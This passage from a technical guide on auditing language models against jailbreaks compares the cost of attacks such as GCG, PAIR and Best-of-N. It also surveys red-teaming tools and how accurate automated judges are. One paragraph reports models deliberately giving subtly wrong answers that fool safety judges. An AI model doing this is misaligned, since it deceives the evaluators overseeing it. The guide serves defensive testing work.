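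Safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3 4B. A version with additional reinforcement learning for safety cost somewhat more to break with templates than the original and about 40% more with PAIR, whose success rate within ten steps dropped from 98% to 75%. Against GCG, the safety-trained version did worse than the original, which never reached 50% risk. The researchers attribute this to the safety training having used natural-language attacks, while GCG produces strings unlike anything in that training.

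There may be a simpler explanation. PAIR tries the plain request first, and at the smallest budgets in the PAIR test the original model was more robust than the safety-trained one. This judge may flag the safety-trained model's answers to plain requests more often, which would have given GCG an initial advantage unrelated to gradients. Sending the plain request ten times to each model would help distinguish the two explanations.

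The Tulu 3 results suggest that auditing a model before its training has finished can underestimate how easy the final model is to break. The version trained on example answers was the hardest to break. Two later stages, one that taught it which answers people prefer and one that rewarded verifiably correct answers, raised the templates' success rate from 50% to 90% and halved the compute they needed.

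The compute required also varied by subject. On the safety-trained Qwen3 model, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk on harassment as on cybercrime. The average over all subjects therefore overstates how well the model resists an attacker interested in cybercrime.

### Why the published totals are safer as ratios

Some compute totals in *Risk Under Pressure* are too small to be consistent with its own formulas. An attack needs at least one step to reach 50% risk. By those formulas, one template step against an 8B target should take about 36 TFLOPs, but the published compute to 50% risk for the Tulu 3 base model is 9.2 TFLOPs. One GCG step should take 246 TFLOPs, but the published total is 59.3.

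Both totals are about a quarter of what they should be. English text has about four characters per token, so the published lengths may be counts of characters. The appendix gives this some support, since it describes cutting each request to 1,000 characters and each response to 1,500 before judging, which would leave the judge with far fewer than 2,000 tokens. But the paper also states that its lengths are exact token counts, and the appendix doesn't resolve the conflict.

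The ratios are more reliable than the TFLOP totals. One GCG step takes 6.8 times as much compute as a template step according to the formulas, and 6.4 times as much according to the published totals. GCG runs also took longer, at three to ten hours on a graphics processor, compared with half an hour to an hour for a template or PAIR run. An auditor can rely on the estimate that a GCG step takes six or seven times as much compute as a template step, but the TFLOP totals aren't reliable enough to set a budget.

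The paper also gives two different source models for its transfer test, in which the researchers optimized GCG strings on one open model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a closed model. The source is an 8B Tulu model in the description of the set-up, but Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results, figures and appendix. The numbers fit only Qwen2.5 0.5B, because the published efficiency and success rate imply at most about 30 TFLOPs per request, whereas GCG needed 521 TFLOPs just to reach 50% risk on the Tulu model. The strings succeeded on 15% of the HarmBench requests and 6% of the second set, so an attacker without the target's weights can have some success with a gradient search on a tiny model. In this test, searching beyond the first few steps added little.

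Running GCG for only ten steps also limits the comparison. GCG changes one token per step, so ten steps couldn't have replaced all 20 tokens in the string. Researchers commonly run it for 500 steps. The results therefore cover only the start of a GCG attack, and a model that "never" reached 50% might have done so at step 50.

The other feature, which favours PAIR, is that the judge saw the rewritten input and the reply but not the original request. In one of the paper's examples, repeated rewriting had turned a request for help with downloading from a piracy site into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. The attacker model probably changed the subject in some of PAIR's other successes too, which would make its true cost per success higher than the published one.

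### Compute, queries, money and expert hours

Other researchers who measured compute ranked attacks differently. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared four families of attack by FLOPs and found that attacks that rewrite the prompt tend to be more efficient than attacks that optimize tokens. Boreiko and colleagues also counted FLOPs, but found that token search did far better. Across ten open models, a random search over tokens succeeded on 89% of requests, GCG on 28% and PAIR on 13%.

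The size of the budget may explain some of this. The random search used a median of about 34,000 TFLOPs per request against Llama 2 7B, dozens of times more than any figure in the table above. An attack whose steps take little compute can lead early and then stop improving, while a slower search continues to improve. But the random search also started from a handwritten template, and GCG did not. That template added no FLOPs but may account for much of the gap between 89% and 28%. Boreiko and colleagues' accounting method would count a jailbreak copied from the internet as zero effort.

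Compute is also a poor measure of how visible an attacker is. He and colleagues argue for counting attempts on the target, because every black-box attack makes them, anyone can count them, and each one risks a warning or an account ban. Outsiders usually don't know how much compute a closed model uses to reply. A gradient search on a stand-in open model uses many FLOPs but adds almost nothing to the count of attempts until the attacker sends the finished string to the target.

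The ranking of attacks can still change with the number of attempts allowed. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search with an attacker model beat Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at five attempts but lost by 91.5% to 96% at 100. Counting attempts also leaves out the tree search's calls to its attacker model, about 45 per request against GPT-5, so He and colleagues report those calls separately.

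The choice of unit can change how an auditor should run a single attack. Hughes and colleagues found that drawing several responses to each random variation did not improve efficiency, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that it can save compute, because the model processes the input only once. An attacker worried about bans would ignore that saving, since each response still counts as an attempt.

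The price of an attack depends partly on who hosts the attacker, judge and target models. Best-of-N with 100 variations per request cost Hughes and colleagues about $9 against GPT-4o and succeeded on 49% of requests. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, it cost $34 and succeeded on 11%. For the cheapest targets, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which a software agent devises the attacks, reports $116 for two runs, with judging making up 54% to 72% of each. *AgenticRed* (2026) reports $500 to $1,000 for a single run of a similar kind, nearly all of it for hosting its own attacker, judge and open target. Queries to GPT-5 cost about $10. These prices go out of date quickly and include the seller's margin, so they are useful for planning an audit but unreliable for comparing models a year apart.

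None of these units measures the skill of the people involved. The formulas of Ehghaghi and colleagues have no term for it, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the work of writing templates. Limbach and colleagues treat human and engineering effort as a separate criterion from compute, because an attack that needs new manual work for every target doesn't scale. For a defender, the distinction matters most when the skilled work is reusable. An expert may need a week to write a template that anyone can then copy without effort. An auditor should therefore log the expert hours spent finding an attack separately from the compute or attempts needed to use it.

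The right unit for comparing attacks depends on the threat model. When a model's weights are published, nobody can ban attackers from using it, so compute is a reasonable measure of what limits them. For an assistant behind a website, the number of attempts matters more because the provider can ban attackers.

The company in the invented audit is in the second position. It has already found much of what it can find through random variation, so its next attacks should be as different from random variation as possible. Running eight templates and up to 20 rounds of refinement on each of the 140 remaining requests would take at most 3,920 attempts, less than a fifth of the number it has already made.

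An audit should also try combining attack methods. He and colleagues combined a single rewrite by an attacker model with random changes and a template. This succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 within 20 attempts, compared with 33% for templates alone and 7% for random changes alone. But against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combination succeeded more often without the template (57%) than with it (46%), perhaps because the model recognized the format. A combined attack can therefore miss weaknesses that its parts would find.

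GCG is a lower priority for this company because its threat model excludes access to the weights. If the company later decides to publish the weights, a 500-step GCG search on the same 140 requests would take about 15 million TFLOPs by the formulas, even with judging only at the end. That is 20 times the compute used in the whole audit so far.

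## Choosing the software

A short script could apply eight templates to the company's 140 remaining requests. An audit of 20,000 attempts also requires retrying failed calls, keeping conversations separate, passing each response to the judge, counting successes by request and saving everything. Audit software automates this work, and most packages include ready-made attacks and judges. The auditor still has to choose the threat model and the success criterion, but every package has default settings, and an auditor who accepts them may be making those choices without noticing.

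### One garak scan from start to finish

garak is a scanner: it has a library of attacks and runs them against whatever target the auditor names. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0, the current one in early December 2026. A probe is a set of prompts, or a procedure for writing them, aimed at one kind of failure.

Suppose an auditor wants to use garak to test whether a model will follow instructions disguised by an encoding. The auditor first picks a generator, garak's term for the connection to the target, which can be a bare model or a whole application with filters. The encoding probes supply the prompts, which optional components called buffs can paraphrase or translate before garak sends them. By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt. It then checks every response for the failure in question, using the detectors recommended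 for each probe. For each pair of probe and detector, it prints a count such as 840/840, meaning that all 840 responses, five to each of 168 prompts, seemed acceptable.

Garak prints a failure rate per response, not ASR@5. Its report file has an entry for every attempt, so the auditor can calculate ASR@5 from it.

A low failure rate can also reflect a lack of ability. In NVIDIA's example, an old GPT-3 model failed on only two encodings, and the more recent ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model probably couldn't read most of the encodings.

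The final report groups results by module, probe and detector, and garak can add a confidence interval to each success rate. It also gives a relative score, which compares the target with a group of other models:

Z = (target's score − mean score of the other models) / standard deviation of their scores

garak's documentation describes anything over +1 as much better than average, but warns that a target can get a great Z-score and still do badly. Suppose the other models resisted a probe 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A target that resisted it 45% of the time would score +1.5 and still fail more often than not.

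garak calculates an overall score by grading each result from 1 to 5. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the score gives more weight to failures on important probes and to uneven performance. It may help a developer follow one system over time, but a company can't compare it with a limit on successful attacks because it isn't an attack success rate.

Before paying for a scan, an auditor can run garak on a built-in dummy target that returns empty text. Any harmful response that a detector reports in this test is a false alarm. The auditor should also keep the copy of garak that produced the report, since later minor or major versions may be unable to read older report files.

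### Conversations, custom audits and routine tests

*PyRIT*, now at version 1.2.1, is a toolkit from Microsoft's AI Red Team for building attacks, including ones that adapt over several turns of a conversation. Testers can write their own attack procedures in Python or work by hand in a graphical interface. PyRIT can also operate a web browser, so it can test a finished product that has no programming interface. PyRIT and garak differ partly in emphasis, since garak now has some adaptive probes and PyRIT has a command-line scanner.

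The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tried PyRIT on AI agents. Its *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) covers hands-on tests and a search for gaps, with threats such as corrupted memory, misuse of tools and attacks involving several agents. This outside assessment covers only one tool, so it doesn't show whether another would have found more.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a general framework for evaluating models, with or without attacks. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver that produces the output, and a scorer. The company could use its 200 requests as the dataset, its rewording attack as the solver and its judge as the scorer. Inspect can also run a model's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where a diverted agent can't damage real systems. The institute released ten versions in September 2026 alone, ending with *inspect-ai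 0.3.271* on September 26, so anyone repeating a run needs to know which version was used.

Promptfoo is mainly for developers who want to test an application every time they change it. A developer writes the tests once, and the system that checks new code runs them automatically. The tests can catch an edit to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that weakens refusals. The package index ecosyste.ms lists 411 versions of Promptfoo between May 2023 and May 28, 2026, when version 0.121.13 came out.

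Inspect and Promptfoo can both store a model's response and reuse it when the same input repeats. This saves money in ordinary testing, but it could invalidate a measurement of repeated attempts, because 100 copies of one stored refusal represent only one attempt. The auditor has to check that each repetition reaches the target model.

### What OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo changes

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo. It announced the purchase on March 9, 2026, subject to the usual closing conditions, and Promptfoo's repository now describes the project as part of OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise to keep the software open source and to keep supporting other companies' models.

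Promptfoo can compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, and OpenAI now has a conflict of interest because it maintains the tool. The open-source licence limits the damage this could do, since anyone can read the tests, keep using an old version or publish a modified one. But OpenAI can still influence which attacks the maintainers add first and which settings become the default, and users would have trouble noticing that an attack was missing. OpenAI also plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and a customer who used only those built-in tests would be relying on OpenAI to test its own product.

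A testing tool's ties to a model developer matter little to a company that wants to find faults in its own assistant. But an outside auditor who tests an OpenAI model with a tool connected to OpenAI should disclose the connection and repeat the main result with a tool from another maintainer, using a judge that the auditor chose. NVIDIA and Microsoft also sell AI products, and Microsoft (2025) has built PyRIT into a commercial testing service. Inspect comes from a government institute, which doesn't compete with the companies it tests.

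### The same attack in different software

Researchers need to compare attacks under equal conditions, but general-purpose tools often don't record enough information to do so. The HarmBench benchmark (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) is still useful for comparison with papers that used it. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer toolbox with 12 attacks, including white-box ones, and a companion package of 13 judges. The toolbox measures queries, time and floating-point operations, and separates the effort of finding an input from the effort of sampling responses to it.

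The AdversariaLLM paper compares the framework with four others, including garak and HarmBench, on five features, and only AdversariaLLM has all five. However, AdversariaLLM's developers chose the features. They also mark garak as lacking evaluation over repeated responses, although garak generates five responses per prompt by default.

Their experiment on implementation errors is better evidence. They ran GCG, the gradient search, on Llama 2 7B with the same weights and requests but different code. Correcting the code raised the success rate by up to 28%.

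Much of that came from a missing whitespace token. GCG looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply with particular words, and some models are very likely to produce a whitespace token before those words. If the software leaves the token out of the target, the string has to overcome that tendency as well as the model's refusal training. The token often disappears when the software converts the reply to text, so a person reading the output wouldn't see the mistake.

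Another error makes attacks look stronger than they are. GCG works on tokens, but a chat user can only type text, and some token sequences can't be produced by typing. This can happen where the request meets the string GCG adds, because the last characters of one and the first of the other may merge into a single token. Older implementations checked only the added string. Checking the whole conversation caught 2% more impossible sequences across 3,000 runs, and made a difference in 94% of them. An auditor who counted those sequences could report successes that no outside attacker could reproduce.

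Standard toolboxes should reduce such errors, but many researchers still publish new attacks as separate code. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) blame inflexible and unreliable frameworks for this, and note that academics get little credit for maintaining them. An auditor who wants to use the newest attack may therefore have to run the code published with it and check that code by hand.

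### Small request sets and hidden settings

A result can be imprecise even when the code is correct. Beyer and colleagues note that common sets of harmful requests have only 100 to 500 entries, and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The company's 60 successes out of 200 give an interval of roughly 24% to 37%. Halving its width would take about 800 requests. Making more attempts at the same 200 wouldn't narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes from which requests are on the list.

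Beyer and colleagues propose that every public set of requests include a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers keep the full set for their main claims. They accept that 50 requests can be enough to reveal a very large effect. Small sets also let researchers without much computing power take part.

The effect of settings was measured by running GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, starting from a reasonable configuration and changing one setting at a time. A request counted as a success if the adversarial string from any optimization step worked.

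| Configuration | Requests on which GCG succeeded |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Chat template from the software library Hugging Face | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
| Filter that also allows characters outside basic English text | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

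Rounding the weights, which saves memory, lowered the success rate by six points. The paper's text gives the drop as 14 points, but that comparison starts from the 85% configuration, which also has a different chat template (the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends). With only 100 requests, a six-point change could be chance, but the 30-point drop without a system prompt is too big to be explained that way.

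An auditor who forgot the system prompt would have judged this model much safer than it was. The same omission would have made Anthropic's Opus 5 look less safe than it is on claude.ai.

Some settings that affect a model's responses are easy to miss. Certain chat templates insert today's date, so the same script sends a different input each day. Processing several prompts together can also change the responses, even at temperature zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, responses generated this way with the standard code matched those from prompts processed alone only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the replacement code in *AdversariaLLM*.

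Runs of the same named attack can use very different amounts of computation. With its default settings, GCG takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for one request, compared with at most about 1,280 for testing candidates in the runs that Ehghaghi and colleagues priced.

### Which tool for which task

| Task | Tool | Maintainer | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for many known weaknesses | garak | NVIDIA | 0.18.0 |
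| Run adaptive conversations, or support human testers | PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.2.1 |
| Build an audit from one's own requests, attack and judge, or test agents in a sandbox | Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.271 (September 26, 2026) |
| Repeat known tests after every software change | Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.121.13 (May 28, 2026) |
| Compare results with papers that used the same benchmark | HarmBench | Center for AI Safety | 2024 release |
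| Run white-box attacks and count their compute | AdversariaLLM | Researchers at the Technical University of Munich | No numbered releases |

Inspect and Promptfoo change so often that newer versions have probably appeared since those dates.

The company has its own requests and a hosted assistant, so Inspect is a sensible base for its main audit. AdversariaLLM would suit the company less well because the toolbox focuses on models with published weights. Its repository, named LLM-QC, has added support for filters since the paper came out, but only for some attacks, not including GCG.

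After the audit, the company could save the inputs that succeeded and have Promptfoo resend them after each change. One try per input would miss most of the remaining failures. Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N inputs succeeded 20% of the time when resent, and at that rate it takes 14 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.956). Passing this test would show only that the old inputs have stopped working.

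### What to record

Another auditor should be able to repeat the run without asking the first one any questions. That requires a record of:

- the exact model version and the dates of the run, along with any filters and tools. For a model run locally, this includes the precision of the weights, the hardware and the batch size (how many prompts the software processes together)
- the full system prompt and chat template, including any date that the software inserted
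- the temperature and other sampling settings, the maximum response length and the number of responses per input
- the full list of requests and the rule for choosing them
- the attack's software version, or the exact code revision if there are no numbered releases. The attack settings include the number of steps and candidates, the stopping rule, any target string, and the attacker model with its own instructions
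- the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success, since two common judges differed by up to 25% on some attacks in Beyer and colleagues' comparison
- the random seeds, which are the numbers that start the software's random choices. Fixing them helps, but different hardware or batch sizes can still change the responses
- every input and response, including refusals and failed calls. For white-box attacks, the tokens themselves are necessary, because text can hide differences between them. If the provider later withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the run, but another judge can still score the saved responses.

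## Judging whether an attack succeeded

In the invented audit, an automatic judge flagged 400 of the company's 20,000 saved responses. No specialist has read them yet, so the 2% and 30% figures measure only how often the judge flagged responses. The assistant may have given usable help with fraud or hacking more or less often than that.

### False alarms, misses and precision

A false positive is a harmless response that the judge flags as a successful attack, and a false negative is a harmful response that it fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

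*ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an automated attack, gives a full count for its judge, a language model. People labelled 279 responses to check it:

| | People: harmful | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 104 | 15 |
| Judge: harmless | 18 | 142 |

Of the 119 responses the judge flagged as harmful, 104 were harmful, a precision of 87%. It flagged 15 of the 157 harmless responses, a false positive rate (FPR) of 9.6%. It missed 18 of the 122 harmful ones, a false negative rate of 14.8%, so its true positive rate (TPR) was 85.2%.

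Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. If α is their true share,

precision = TPR · α / (TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α))

In this test α was 44%. With the same error rates, the judge's precision would drop to about 15% on a set where only 2% of responses were harmful. A well-defended target gives few harmful responses, so a judge that did well on a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms in an audit.

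### From word lists to experts

The simplest judge searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts everything else as a success. This word matching takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but a response can avoid every phrase on the list and still be unhelpful. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0% under word matching, the highest of eight attacks, but only 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. In 31 of its 50 final responses, the open model Vicuna had just translated the request back into English.

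*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges, word matching and GPT-4, with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. Word matching flagged 53.2% of the harmless responses and GPT-4 flagged 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the harmful ones.

A classifier learns from labelled examples to judge whether an attack succeeded. HarmBench's classifier is a version of the open model Llama 2 13B. An auditor can run it on one graphics processor and keep the same copy for years, so the judging is repeatable. However, it judges harm as its training examples define it. Content-moderation classifiers, which look for hateful or violent language, can miss a harmful answer written in neutral words.

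A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions. The best known set comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) · (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content. Running and judging a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests cost less than $1 with a small commercial model.

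Human judgment costs far more. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. At that price the company would pay nearly $37,000 to label all 20,000 responses, and fraud specialists would charge more. People also disagree with each other. The three experts who labelled the 100 responses above agreed 93% of the time.

Souly and colleagues used their labels to test nine automatic judges, including these six:

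| Judge | Average judge score minus human score, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Correlation with the human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a general scale of harm | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

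A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge ranked the jailbreaks exactly as people did. Word matching tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks highest, so an auditor who relied on it would have focused the next round on the wrong attacks.

### Answers that sound harmful but don't help

Word matching does so badly partly because jailbreaks can make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to answer everything, so any drop in its scores had to come from reduced ability. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. An odd encoding may get past the refusal training but leave the model unable to give a useful answer.

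Some models give bad answers even though they could give good ones. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that leading models sometimes respond to a harmful request with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless. These responses fooled every judge the researchers tested that relied on the output alone, and more capable models were better at producing them.

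If success means usable help, counting incorrect answers as successes inflates the measured success rate. This is little reassurance to the developer, because the next version of the model might answer correctly. The behaviour varied unpredictably even between models of the same family, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

Panfilov and colleagues could detect the deception with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. An auditor without white-box access can't use these probes, but can run suspicious code in a sandbox to see whether it works. For most other answers, the auditor needs a specialist who can spot the error, because a layperson is likely to make the same mistake as the automatic judge.

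### Changes that shouldn't affect the verdict

The style of a response can also change a judge's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on 100 responses, half of them harmful, then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories. A person who labelled the stories without seeing the original labels agreed with every original label, but the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12% before the rewrite.

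This could make attacks that ask for fiction look weaker than they are. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a different classifier gave an attack based on a fictional scenario a success rate of 0%, while the prompted judge gave it 37.3%. Those responses have no human labels, so it is unclear which figure is closer to the true rate.

Deliberate changes did more damage. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four classifiers on the original responses, missed every harmful one. They edited the responses directly, but they think an attacker could probably get some target models to add such text. A low success rate under one classifier may therefore mean only that the attack produces harmful responses that the classifier misses.

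Prompted judges are also sensitive to their instructions. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm and had one judge model use each set to score six targets' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. The harmful share for the target DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure could move it by 20.1 points. The safest and least safe targets ranked the same under all 12 versions, but some in the middle swapped places. Scores for copyright requests varied by far the most, with a range of 39.6 points, compared with 3.5 for cybercrime, so the company's list of fraud and hacking requests should be less affected than HarmBench as a whole. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording was best.

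A judge may not follow even careful instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context or definition of safety they were given conflicted with their built-in definition. The company can check for this by giving its judge a few responses that would get different verdicts under the company's definition and the usual one, such as a bloodthirsty rant with no usable information.

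### A Coin Flip for Safety

Developers usually test a judge on ordinary harmful and harmless text, but an audit applies it to the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how that difference affects accuracy by running five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attacks were plain repeated requests, GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, Best-of-N and PAIR. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the response wouldn't work.

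The researchers then picked 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four widely used judges were right 53% or 57% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures). The HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the score at which a judge flags a response as harmful wouldn't have helped much. When the judge JailJudge was given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama 3.1 8B, it scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

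These figures describe a hard subset of responses. To save money, the researchers first ran the small StrongREJECT model on every response and had people label only those it flagged, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a judge is right on all 900 plain refusals and on 55 of 100 hard cases. Its accuracy on the hard cases is close to chance, but its overall accuracy is 95.5%. This is one way a judge can agree with people in its developer's tests and still be unreliable on the responses that determine the success rate. The study also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because people didn't label the responses it left unflagged.

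The paper reports 1,437 harmful labels (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages appear to be swapped, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. StrongREJECT's precision on this material was therefore about 22%.

In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), by contrast, people confirmed 94.2% of the responses that a majority of three language models had flagged. The attacks, targets and judges all differed between studies, so an auditor can't rely on a precision figure from another paper.

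The three-model vote may not have made the difference. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on several requests and were still wrong, and their average scores didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings. Panels do reduce the influence of one lenient judge if the others are stricter. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had to replace a panel of three because one member confirmed at least 99% of the responses it reviewed. The new panel requires four votes out of five, as in Franco's audit, but it can't correct a mistake that all five judges make.

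The judge's precision also varies by attack. In the paper's main example, Best-of-N ranked first by the usual success rate, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on its responses.

### How rare errors add up

Best-of-N suffers most because it makes so many attempts, up to 10,000 per request in that study. Each harmless response is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K harmless responses is

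1 − (1 − f)^K

The more attempts an auditor makes per request, the fewer mistakes the judge can make per response. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, an auditor who makes 10,000 attempts per request would report an ASR@10,000 of about 63% for a target that never gave a harmful answer. With 100 attempts per request, the same judge would produce a false success on about 1% of requests.

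In Nguyen and colleagues' test of repeated, unaltered requests, word matching similarly counted a success on every request, twice as many as the prompted judge did. Some of the responses it counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

### Newer judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human labels. Five of the judges need an underlying language model, and all five used the same one. JADES performed best. It splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response that address each one, scores them and adds up the scores. On 400 responses, including refusals, it matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. On a harder set of 330 responses without refusals, the figures were 95.2% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both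 sets.

JADES's developers made the first set, which might have favoured JADES, but a rival judge's developers made the second. All the responses came from older models, the newest being GPT-4o mini, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

A judge prompted to give a single overall verdict classified 85.5% of the harder set correctly, but its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it flagged as harmful were not. Its accuracy could still be high because only 22% of the responses in that set were harmful.

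The HarmBench classifier was right on 88.3% of Mu's first set but only 45% of one combination in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The absence of refusals can't fully explain the gap, since the classifier also did fairly well on the harder set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge had already misclassified every harmless response as harmful, and another judge is likely to make the same error.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports another new judge, with a smaller average error than its competitors on the human labels from both StrongREJECT and HarmBench. The paper also reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision with the share of harmful responses found. On the StrongREJECT labels, the new judge scored 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the underlying model, and a plain prompted judge scored 0.07 to 0.58. On the HarmBench labels, the new judge scored 0.54 to 0.79, and a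 check of the response's opening words reached 0.74. Auditors still need to measure the error rates of the better 2026 judges, even though these judges make fewer errors.

Even a false positive rate of 3.9% would be too high if it applied to all the company's responses. The judge would wrongly flag about 770 of the roughly 19,700 harmless ones, nearly twice the company's total number of flags. However, most of the company's responses are plain refusals, which are easier to judge.

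### Correcting the company's results

The company asks its fraud and security specialists to read 100 of the 400 flagged responses, chosen at random. They find usable help in 70. The judge's precision is therefore about 70%, so about 280 of the 400 flags are real, and the estimated success rate per attempt falls from 2% to 1.4%. With only 100 readings, the precision could plausibly be from 60% to 78%, which puts the rate between 1.2% and 1.6%.

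ASR@100 needs a different calculation because one real success is enough for a request to count. Suppose that 20 of the 60 flagged requests have one flag each, 10 have two, and the other 30 share the remaining 360, or about 12 each. If each flag has an independent 70% chance of being real, a request with k flags has at least one real success with probability 1 − 0.3^k. The expected number of requests with a real success is

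20 · 0.7 + 10 · 0.91 + 30 · (almost 1) ≈ 53

This is 26.5% of the 200 requests. Multiplying 30% by 0.7 would give 21%, which is too low because it treats a request with 12 flags as if it had only one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected its success rates this way, so it lowered them too much where Best-of-N had several flags on the same request. The paper does recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

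The 26.5% figure depends on the judge's errors being independent, and they may not be. If the 120 false alarms had fallen at random across the 200 requests, about 90 requests would have had at least one. Only 60 have any flags, so the errors are evidently concentrated on particular requests. If the judge misreads every response to one request about forged invoices, for example, all 12 flags on that request could be false. In the worst case, false alarms would account for every flag on the 30 requests with one or two flags and on six of the others. Only 24 requests, or 12%, would then have a real success.

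The specialists can avoid this assumption by reading the flagged responses to each request only until they find a real success. With a precision of 70%, this would take about 76 readings, fewer than the random sample required, though more if some requests have only false alarms. The company still needs the random sample to estimate the success rate per attempt, because stopping early leaves most of the flagged responses to the worst requests unread.

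The specialists also read 200 of the 19,600 unflagged responses and find one with usable help. At that rate, there would be about 98 missed successes, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 540. Counting the 98 would bring the rate per attempt back up to 1.9%, close to the original figure. The missed successes could change ASR@100 even more if they fall on some of the 140 requests with no flags, which the company has been counting as failures of the attack.

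### Which responses the experts should read

The company has been combining a few expert labels with many automatic verdicts by splitting the responses into groups, having experts label a sample from each, and weighting each result by the size of its group:

0.02 · 0.70 + 0.98 · 0.005 ≈ 1.9%

The unflagged group contributes most of the uncertainty because it is large and the experts read little of it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, split its responses more finely by judge score. One person labelled 250 of them, with extra labels just above and below the threshold, where a small scoring error changes the verdict. After weighting, the corrections to the four success rates ranged from −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points and didn't reverse the main comparisons.

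The company could do the same with its unflagged responses. Another 200 chosen at random would mostly be refusals, so it would learn more by reading mainly responses that scored just below the threshold. It would also need to read some from every other group and weight the results to account for the uneven sampling.

Another method uses the judge's two error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

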